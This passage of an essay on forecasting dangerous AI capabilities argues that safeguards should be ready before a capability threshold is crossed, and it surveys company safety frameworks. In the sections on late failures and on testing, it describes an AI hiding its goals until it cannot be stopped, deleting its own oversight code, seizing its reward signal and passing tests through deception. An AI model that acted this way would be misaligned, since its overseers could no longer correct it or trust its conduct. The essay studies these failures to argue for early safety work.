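| Cybench (professional hacking competitions) | 35% | 62% | 82% |
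| Annualised revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $4.7 billion | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |
| Americans who call technology the country's most important problem | about 0.4% | 2% | about 0.6% |

The median forecast was almost exact on two benchmarks and too high on a third. The worst miss was on Cybench, the benchmark closest to a dangerous ability. Epoch AI suspects, based on the forecasters' written reasons, that some ignored the existing trend and others expected companies to hide high scores to avoid scrutiny. The second mistake is about how companies behave, so a better understanding of AI would not have prevented it.

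Extending the trend would have improved forecasts on Cybench, but it would not have helped on every question. The survey gave an outdated figure for revenue, and the true starting value was about $6.4 billion. Even tripling that, at the top of the growth rates many forecasters assumed, gives $19.2 billion, far below the outcome. On SWE-bench Verified, some forecasters relied on the usual pattern in which scores climb quickly through the middle of the range and level off near the top, and their forecasts were too high. On RE-Bench, different extrapolations produced different forecasts, and it was not always clear which past scores forecasters had used.

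The survey also covered danger more directly. OpenAI rated its models' risk in four areas, and respondents gave the probability that each rating would rise during the year. Their medians were 60% for cybersecurity, 65% for the ability to act autonomously, and 30% for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. All three ratings rose, while OpenAI dropped the fourth area, persuasion. The three forecasts have a Brier score (the average squared gap between probability and outcome, where lower is better) of 0.26. Answering 50% every time would have scored 0.25. The forecasts show no sign of skill, though three questions are too few to prove there was none.

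The weapons forecast was wrong, apparently because respondents misjudged the easier of two ways a model could earn OpenAI's "high" rating. The model had to either help an expert develop a novel threat or give meaningful help to someone with basic training. Many respondents argued that truly novel threats were beyond the models, and Epoch AI's reviewer knows of no evidence against this. But they also doubted that models could do much for novices, and there they seem to have been wrong.

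### Biological risk

In *Forecasting LLM-Enabled Biorisk and the Efficacy of Safeguards*, the Forecasting Research Institute surveyed 46 experts in biology and biosecurity and 22 generalist forecasters about human-caused epidemics. The median expert put the yearly risk of one that kills 100,000 people at 0.3%. This rose to 1.5% assuming that language models had gained several abilities, including matching a top team of virologists on a laboratory troubleshooting test.

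This forecast is conditional on an ability arriving. Yudkowsky allowed in his essay that such forecasts can be useful even when nobody can predict when the ability will arrive. But the fivefold increase is hard to check, because even with the increase, most years would pass without such an epidemic.

The condition itself is easier to check. SecureBio, a biosecurity organisation, and the Center for AI Safety built the Virology Capabilities Test, which asks how to fix problems in complex laboratory procedures. *AIs are expert level at many virology skills* reports that expert virologists with internet access averaged 22.1% on questions in their own specialities. OpenAI's o3 scored 43.8% on the test and beat 94% of the experts on the same specialised questions. These figures don't prove that o3 had met the institute's condition, since a top team should do better than a typical expert, but they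 put a publicly released model close to an ability that the study presented as hypothetical. Epoch AI also mentions research in which both superforecasters and biology experts drastically underestimated how much help models could give.

### The length of tasks

Since 2025 many forecasters have relied on a trend measured by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* defines the 50% time horizon as the length of task, measured by how long it takes a human, at which an AI agent should succeed half the time. In early 2025 the best public model had a horizon of about 50 minutes on software and research tasks, and METR estimated that this figure had doubled about every seven months since 2019.

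The trend then steepened. *METR time horizons now 10x year* puts recent growth at about tenfold a year, up from threefold before 2024, so the horizon doubles roughly every three and a half months. It predicts a return to slower growth in 2026 or 2027. Extrapolated over 21 months, a horizon of 50 minutes grows to less than 7 hours if it doubles every seven months, and to more than 53 hours if it doubles twice as fast.

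Some of that growth may reflect the scale used to measure it. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed results from 26 AI systems on 228 tasks and found that tasks that take people 2 minutes and tasks that take them 30 minutes are almost equally hard for AI. A model's time horizon can therefore rise from 3 minutes to 30 with little real improvement, while the next tenfold rise, to 5 hours, takes much more. A forecaster who extrapolated from the pace between 3 and 30 minutes would overestimate how fast the horizon would grow after that.

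Other checks support the trend's growth rate more than the absolute time horizons. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, tried different ways of handling the human completion times. The doubling time always changed by less than 10%, but a plausible systematic error in the human times would shift every horizon by a factor of 2.3 in either direction.

Benchmark tasks also differ from ordinary work. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam (2026) compared horizons inferred from benchmarks with figures that OpenAI and Google published about their internal use of AI. At 80% reliability, the benchmark horizons were 33 times as long as OpenAI's and 41 times as long as Google's, and the gap was growing. Both sets of figures may be accurate, because work inside a company is messier than a benchmark task. But anyone forecasting when a danger will arrive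 has to decide which kind of work the danger resembles. METR's researchers are also finding measurement harder, as Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) acknowledge in the full title of their report, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*.

### The break in OpenAI's pretraining loss

In November 2026 OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, published the company's record of loss, the quantity that was supposed to be predictable. *Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026) argued that companies should compare their models' loss and use it in shared safety standards. The figures cover 13 models since GPT-3.5, all measured on the same private sample of OpenAI's code.

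Cotra and Denain (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, fitted two straight lines to the data for METR. Loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after that, 7.1 times as fast. According to overfeed.news' *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026), GPT-4 had a loss of about 0.91, and a model with a loss of about 0.76 began to produce groundbreaking results in mathematics. At the earlier rate, that improvement would have taken nearly seven years from GPT-4's release in 2023, but OpenAI achieved it in 2026.

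People disagree about how surprising this should have been. gw (2026), in *gw's Shortform*, points out that OpenAI was widely known to have struggled with pretraining for two years, and that its president had described a model of about March 2026 as two years of research coming to fruition at once. On this reading, the break reflects OpenAI catching up. That explanation is sensible, but gw offered it after seeing the graph. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, reports that the philosopher Toby Ord suspects the shape of the graph is an artefact of measurement. Mowshowitz thinks this is possible but unlikely.

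Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026), a Swedish news report, describes METR's attempts to explain why the break in the loss trend does not appear in two indices of overall capability. Since the break, loss has been falling four to ten times faster than before, depending on the fit. METR researchers suggest that models also differ in how well they use a long output, for instance to reason step by step, and that improving this raises benchmark scores without lowering loss.

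Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, agrees in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026) that loss can forecast how strong a model will be after pretraining, but notes that it doesn't account for the reinforcement learning that follows. Anthropic's loss also seems to have fallen faster in 2026, though less clearly than OpenAI's. Earlier, by contrast, OpenAI's loss was barely moving around the arrival of reasoning models, when three of four capability measures sped up, according to Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated*.

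Mowshowitz quotes Yudkowsky's response to Pachocki's graph, which was that nobody on Earth had predicted which abilities would appear at which level of loss. Outsiders could hardly have done so, because the dataset is private. But Yudkowsky identified the missing step, since a forecast of loss can tell us when an ability will appear only if someone knows the level of loss at which it appears. Pachocki has now offered one such level, and expects further transformative abilities at a loss of 0.68 to 0.70. A developer starting from 0.76 would reach that range in about five to six months at the new rate, or in roughly three to four years at the old one. Nobody has said which abilities would count as transformative, so the prediction will be hard to score.

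### AI that speeds up AI research

Past trends are a poorer guide once AI contributes to its own development. Cotra's *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (2026) summarises METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) as finding that capabilities at Anthropic had improved about twice as fast in the year to October 2026 as in the year before, and that AI was probably the main reason the faster pace had continued. Cotra estimates that AI would have to make researchers about ten times as productive to double the pace of progress, because experiments and computing power also limit it. If the speed-up compounds, a naive extrapolation leads to superintelligence within a year.

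Outsiders can't check much of this because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. METR acknowledged that much of the redacted evidence could plausibly be interpreted in several ways. The redactions put most forecasters in the position Yudkowsky described in 2017, when he argued that people outside the leading project would be badly placed to foresee a breakthrough because they would not know what its members knew.

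Taken at face value, METR's findings imply much earlier dates than most outside researchers had projected. Cotra counts *AI 2027*, a scenario in which automated AI research leads to a surge in capabilities, among those later projections. But Cotra calls the tenfold estimate very uncertain and thinks a substantially higher or lower figure is plausible. The forecasts remain unsettled, and it is too early to tell which are wrong because the dates have not yet arrived.

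### From a score to a date

Suppose the trends were perfectly reliable. A forecaster would still need to know how capable an AI must be to pose a given danger. Say that agents can now complete tasks of 10 hours, that this length doubles every four months, and that an agent could carry out a damaging cyberattack alone once it manages tasks of somewhere between 40 and 320 hours. The agents reach 40 hours after two doublings, in 8 months, and 320 hours after five, in 20 months. In general, if $d$ is the doubling time and $k$ is the ratio of the highest plausible threshold to the lowest, the range of dates is

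$$\Delta t = d \log_2 k = 4 \times \log_2 8 = 12 \text{ months}$$

Only better knowledge of the threshold, for example from trials against realistic defences, would shorten those 12 months; better forecasts of the score would not. The errors described above can be converted into months in the same way. With a four-month doubling time, ErnestScribbler's factor of 2.3 moves a date by about 5 months, and Naam's factor of 33 moves it by about 20.

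Faster progress makes the date more certain but also brings the earliest possible date closer. If task length doubled every seven months, the same threshold would be 14 to 35 months away, a range of 21 months. If it doubled every four months, the threshold would be 8 to 20 months away, a range of 12 months. If the doubling time itself could be anything from three and a half to seven months, the threshold could be anywhere from 7 to 35 months away.

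The calculation treats the threshold as fixed, but it may change. Defenders who patch their software faster raise the task length an attack requires. Better tools for agents may lower it, and so may a human accomplice who does the steps the agent can't.

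## The argument for building safety in before dangerous capabilities appear

If nobody can say when an AI will cross a capability threshold, it seems reckless to prepare only once it has. The full argument runs as follows:

1. Some failures appear only after an AI crosses a capability threshold.
2. An AI past that threshold may resist correction.
3. Developers cannot date the crossing closely.
4. So they must have the safeguards ready beforehand.

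The forecasting record supports the claim about timing, at least for dates more than a year or two away. The premises about late failures and resistance come mainly from Arbital.

### Failures that appear late

Arbital calls these late failures context disasters and illustrates them with a deliberately oversimplified story. Programmers train an AI to produce smiles. While the AI is weak, it can make people smile only by doing its tasks well. Later it gains control of some simple robots and discovers tickling, so the programmers alter its goal to exclude tickling. The AI then reads Wikipedia and works out that giving people heroin would score far higher than anything it has tried. It remembers how the programmers responded to tickling and predicts that they would alter its goal again, so it behaves reassuringly until nobody can stop it.

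Two mechanisms are at work here. One is a wider choice of options. Let $\Pi_1$ be the policies open to the AI while it is weak and $\Pi_2$ the larger set open to it later. As before, $U$ is the AI's goal and $V$ is what people value, with zero now standing for the outcome if nobody had run the AI. In simplified form, Arbital's condition is

$$\mathbb{E}\big[V \mid \underset{\pi \in \Pi_1}{\operatorname{argmax}}\ \mathbb{E}[U \mid \pi]\big] > 0 \qquad \text{but} \qquad \mathbb{E}\big[V \mid \underset{\pi \in \Pi_2}{\operatorname{argmax}}\ \mathbb{E}[U \mid \pi]\big] < 0$$

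$U$ does not change; only the set of options grows. An unforeseen maximum causes a context disaster in this way if the AI can reach it only after testing.

The other mechanism is deception, which the philosopher Nick Bostrom called a "treacherous turn". The AI's present behaviour leads its programmers to expect a good long-term outcome, but the AI already expects one they would hate. Arbital also describes a rarer kind of failure, in which a design goes wrong just because it does more computation. For example, an AI might begin to consider theories in which the universe is unimaginably large, and let tiny probabilities of enormous effects dominate its decisions.

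However, the tickling in the story was an early warning that the goal was wrong. The programmers could still have replaced the goal at that point, but they suppressed the symptom instead. So the argument still applies if late failures give some warning beforehand but developers misread it.

Resistance to correction can also stay hidden during testing. In another of Arbital's examples, programmers install code that detects a certain kind of bad thought, suspends the AI and lets them edit its goal. The code works throughout the development phase, but a more advanced version of the AI realises that the code can only lower its score, and deletes it. This is another case of the off-switch threshold, which Arbital treats as a deadline. By the time an AI understands its own situation, Arbital argues, its programmers should have removed its reasons to prevent shutdown or deceive them. They should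 also have a backup system that can catch its first intention to hide its thoughts.

### How much lead time

Suppose developers knew that the threshold was six years away and that the safeguards would take three years to build. They could wait three years before starting, but no longer, because an AI that resists correction would leave them no time for repairs after the threshold. So even when the date is certain, developers need to build the safeguards beforehand, because failures appear late and the AI may resist correction. If the date is uncertain, they also need to start early enough to leave a margin.

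The size of the margin depends on how much risk of being late the developers will accept. If the work takes $L$ years and they accept a probability $\varepsilon$ of being late, they must start at

$$s = Q(\varepsilon) - L$$

where $Q(\varepsilon)$ is the time by which the threshold has a probability $\varepsilon$ of having arrived. Say that it is equally likely to arrive at any time between 2 and 10 years from now. There is a 5% chance that it arrives within 2.4 years, so developers who accept that risk should have started three years of work 0.6 years ago.

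| Start of a three-year project | Completion | Chance that the threshold comes first |
|---|---|---|
| 0.6 years ago | 2.4 years from now | 5% |
| Now | 3 years from now | 12.5% |
| 3 years from now (planning on the median date) | 6 years from now | 50% |

Better forecasts would let the developers start later. If the range narrowed to between 5 and 7 years, with the same median, they could wait 2.1 years and still meet the 5% limit. Uncertainty about how long the work takes would require them to start earlier. If the work were equally likely to take two years or four, they should have started 1.2 years ago.

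The formula assumes that developers can do all the work at any time, but some safeguards may need testing on a model that is already close to the threshold. If the last six months of work require such a model, and the next model will cross the threshold in two months, the developers would have to hold back the next model for four months, however early they had started the rest of the work.

### Preparing for failures nobody can describe

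If developers can't predict what a mature AI will do, early preparation is more urgent but also harder, because they don't know exactly what to guard against. Arbital proposes using theory to look for kinds of failure rather than particular strategies. Its page on foreseeable difficulties points out that some late failures begin without any earlier plan by the AI, so even perfect access to the weaker AI's thoughts would give no warning of them. Yudkowsky and alexei add that practice on AIs less capable than people may not prepare anyone for these problems.

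Arbital's *AI safety mindset* gives the related advice to fix flaws even when they seem too exotic to matter. It compares an AI to a space probe whose software would crash if seven planets lined up. NASA's engineers would fix the bug rather than calculate the odds and move on, because the probe's software should not crash at all. According to the page, the makers of a word processor could reasonably wait for a customer to complain, but the stricter standard applies to systems such as probes and nuclear reactors, where a failure is catastrophic and nobody can fix it afterwards.

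The Omni Test applies this standard to an AI's goals. The test is whether the AI would harm people if it knew everything and could do anything. If so, Arbital considers the design faulty even if the AI is now too weak to act on it, because the programmers are spending computing power on a search that will hurt them if it succeeds. The smile-producing AI fails the test on its first day, years before it learns about heroin. Applying the test doesn't require predicting the AI's strategy or when it will progress, so the test works even if the claims about conduct and timing are both true.

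But the Omni Test is a thought experiment, and answering it requires knowing what the AI would want. Developers can't read a trained neural network's goals off its parameters the way programmers can read a goal they wrote by hand. The standard is also extremely strict, since a small error in a goal may matter a great deal if the agent is omnipotent. A reader observes in a comment under the page that advice of this kind is often an implicit claim about costs and benefits, and the page doesn't estimate either.

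### The safety-test objection

The philosopher John Danaher raised an objection he considers forceful, which is that developers could test an AI in a constrained environment before releasing it, and rigorous tests should ensure that it poses no existential risk. The reply is that an AI that behaves well only because it is being observed would pass such tests. Danaher worried that this reply seems to mean no amount of evidence could ever rule out a treacherous turn.

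Yudkowsky answered with an analogy about a con man. Someone is supposed to give you a billion dollars on Wednesday, in a deal that would let a swindler steal ten billion from you instead. You learn nothing by asking the person for five-dollar bills on Tuesday, because a swindler would hand them over as readily as an altruist. If you start out thinking there is a 10% chance that the person is a swindler, and both kinds of person always pass the test, you should still think the chance is 10% after 100 tests.

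This reply is weaker if the con man sometimes slips up. If he does so in 1% of tests, 100 clean results reduce the suspicion that he is a swindler from 10% to about 4%. Tests therefore provide evidence about an AI that is bad at deception, or bad at telling a test from real use, but that evidence weakens as the AI improves. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) lists among its limitations that models may recognise tests more often than the company believes, and that relevant abilities and tendencies might change suddenly with scale.

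Yudkowsky also limited the claim to short-term outward behaviour. Developers could still learn something from a permanent record of an AI's thoughts if it captured the AI's first intention to conceal them. Danaher later compared the worry to sceptical theism, the view that apparent evils such as malaria may serve a good God's hidden purpose. Arbital rejects the comparison because a con man has an obvious motive to seem trustworthy, whereas any explanation of how malaria serves a benevolent goal is strained.

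### Problems that nobody has modelled

Someone may accept all this and still doubt that work done years ahead will be useful. The reader who complained that nobody had described a dangerous capability state for self-referential reasoning also made a broader point, that researchers often have no explicit model of the problems they want to solve early. Describing the dangerous state would help show that the problem matters and help researchers work out what the problem is. The reader's comment under Arbital's page is unsigned in the surviving copy.

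Building such models can be part of the early work. Arbital's best example is AIXI, a mathematical design for a general intelligence by the AI researcher Marcus Hutter. AIXI maximises a reward signal, and Hutter imagined that its creators would train it by controlling that signal. Nick Hay, a student of Hutter, pointed out that AIXI would get more reward by seizing control of the signal. Because the design was fully formal, nobody could reply that it meant something else. Hay found this serious flaw through theory, although nobody could build AIXI because it would need unlimited computing power.

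It is less clear how much developers can learn from such results about the systems they actually build. Arbital acknowledged that the algorithms of its day could hardly display these problems except in rigged demonstrations, which is why most research on correctable AI assumed unlimited computing power. With language models, researchers can now study early forms of some of these problems in real systems. This gives them a reason to start before the threshold, but not necessarily decades before.

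### Learning as one goes

If progress is continuous enough, developers may be able to find each new problem while it is small. Google DeepMind adopted a version of this view in *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (Shah, Irpan and colleagues, 2025), which assumes "approximate continuity", meaning that there will be no large jumps in general capability as long as inputs such as computing power and research effort grow gradually. Progress could still be very fast in calendar time, because the inputs may grow fast once AI automates research. The assumption lets the company test its methods as it goes and plan only for abilities that could plausibly arise over the next several increases in scale.

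A toy example shows when this works. Let $x$ be how far an AI can push a flawed goal, and let the value to people be $V(x) = 10x - x^2$.

| How far the AI can push its goal ($x$) | Value to people ($V$) |
|---|---|
| 2 | 16 |
| 5 | 25 |
| 8 | 16 |
| 10 | 0 |
| 12 | −24 |

Developers who increase $x$ in small steps and measure $V$ honestly will see $V$ fall once $x$ passes 5, well before $V$ turns negative. They get no such warning if they jump from 5 to 12, or if the AI shows them what they hope to see. The Pythia experiments also suggest that a dangerous ability could appear abruptly while general capability grows smoothly.

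Shah and colleagues nevertheless accept that developers must prepare for severe harms before they have clear evidence of the capabilities that would cause them, and they consider it plausible that powerful AI will arrive by 2030. They therefore want "anytime" mitigations, which developers can quickly add to existing training methods. In the lead-time example, developers could wait 2.15 years before starting on a safeguard that takes three months to install, whereas they would have needed to start on the slower one 0.6 years ago. But someone still has to do the research that makes a safeguard quick to install. The company plans early work over a shorter horizon and leaves novel risks from superintelligence for later.

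*Unpredictability and the Increasing Difficulty of AI Alignment for Increasingly Intelligent AI* argues that even continuous progress would make "just in time" safety work harder. A more intelligent agent finds more extreme ways to maximise a slightly wrong goal, so developers must know its goal ever more accurately. Likewise, in the toy example, a flaw that is harmless at $x = 5$ is serious at $x = 12$. This shows that the task gets harder, but not that it gets harder faster than the tools improve, and Shah and colleagues expect AI systems to do a growing share of the safety work.

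### Testing for thresholds and leaving a buffer

The leading companies test for dangerous abilities and try to act before a model reaches them, rather than finishing their safeguards years ahead. Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) requires a full assessment before the first external deployment of a new frontier model, with an exception for some low-risk deployments. A later version needs another assessment if it is materially more capable and the improvement could undermine the earlier case for accepting the risk. The assessment includes "early warning evaluations", with alert thresholds meant to flag a model that might reach a critical level before the next assessment. Google gives no figure for this safety buffer, but may test more often or move the alert thresholds if progress speeds up. It also says it may choose specific safeguards only once a model reaches a given level, because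 it can't always anticipate which ones will be appropriate.

Anthropic's 2023 policy called for a buffer equivalent to a sixfold scale-up between a tested model and a threshold. The company dropped the number a year later because, according to the changelog in its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), the science of evaluations was too immature to set a precise buffer. In its public log of updates, Anthropic (2026) also admits that its tests in one area were never designed to establish the sixfold margin.

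A fixed buffer in scale also runs out sooner as progress accelerates. The current policy gives the example of a ninefold yearly increase in effective scale, from three times as much computing power and algorithms three times as efficient. At that rate, a sixfold buffer lasts about 10 months ($\ln 6 / \ln 9 \approx 0.82$ years). At double the rate of progress, which the policy equates with an 81-fold yearly increase, the buffer lasts about 5 months. Anthropic now publishes risk reports every three to six months. It must also publish an analysis within 30 days of determining that a model in internal use could pose significantly greater risks from misalignment or automated research than those it has already publicly analysed.

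Tests can stop being informative just when developers need them. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* explains that Claude Opus 4.6 had saturated most of Anthropic's autonomy tests, so the company relied mainly on a survey of 16 employees to judge that the model had not reached the threshold of being able to automate entry-level research. Anthropic acknowledged in February 2026 that this threshold was becoming harder to rule out with confidence. It published a report on the risk of sabotage by the model without waiting to conclude that the model had crossed the threshold.

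By November Anthropic had gone further, declaring in a filing quoted by Zinner (2026) in *Derived from Lagging Indicators* that it had met its threshold for AI-driven acceleration of research, based on expected future models and its overall rate of progress. An earlier version of the filing admitted that Anthropic had previously noticed a significant acceleration only after it happened. Acting on a forecast can compensate for that delay, but outsiders can't check the forecast.

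OpenAI requires adequate safeguards before deployment for models with "High" capability, and during development too for those with "Critical" capability (quoted in All Global News' *OpenAI May Loosen AI Safeguards Amidst Competition*). In cybersecurity, a model is Critical if, for example, it can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected systems without human help. On 7 August, OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) announced that the company could not rule out that Astra, an unreleased model, met the Critical threshold. OpenAI paused internal work with Astra that didn't meet stricter security requirements and began monitoring all of the model's agentic uses, including during training. On 1 September, in *Path to Astra*, OpenAI concluded that the model did meet the threshold.

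OpenAI acted more than three weeks before it was sure, as a safety margin is meant to allow. But the pause implies that some work with Astra was running under weaker controls when the results came in. For this danger, late action could still help, because people can restrict and monitor a model that is good at hacking. They might not be able to do that with an AI that was already hiding its intentions. Testing with a margin is therefore a more reasonable policy for misuse than for the failures Arbital describes. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*, reports that OpenAI is revising its framework and that the new monitoring adds about 20% in computing costs.

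When a buffer turns out to be too small, developers can still pause until their safeguards catch up, but competition makes them reluctant to promise this. According to GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, Anthropic originally committed to pause if its safeguards weren't ready for the next level. The company dropped that pledge in February 2026, and Semafor reports that an executive explained that unilateral commitments made little sense if competitors were "blazing ahead". Anthropic still promises to delay if it is clearly in the lead with a highly capable model and lacks a strong argument that it has contained catastrophic risk. Fortune reported in 2025 that OpenAI would consider releasing a critical-risk model if a rival had already released a similar one.

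Anthropic has since slowed down voluntarily. On 30 November 2026 its chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced that the company had paused the general release of new advanced models so that safety and security measures could keep up, as Eadicicco (2026) reports in *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*. The pause applies to release, and Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, still calls a halt to AI development infeasible and undesirable. He proposes legal speed limits on AI that improves itself.
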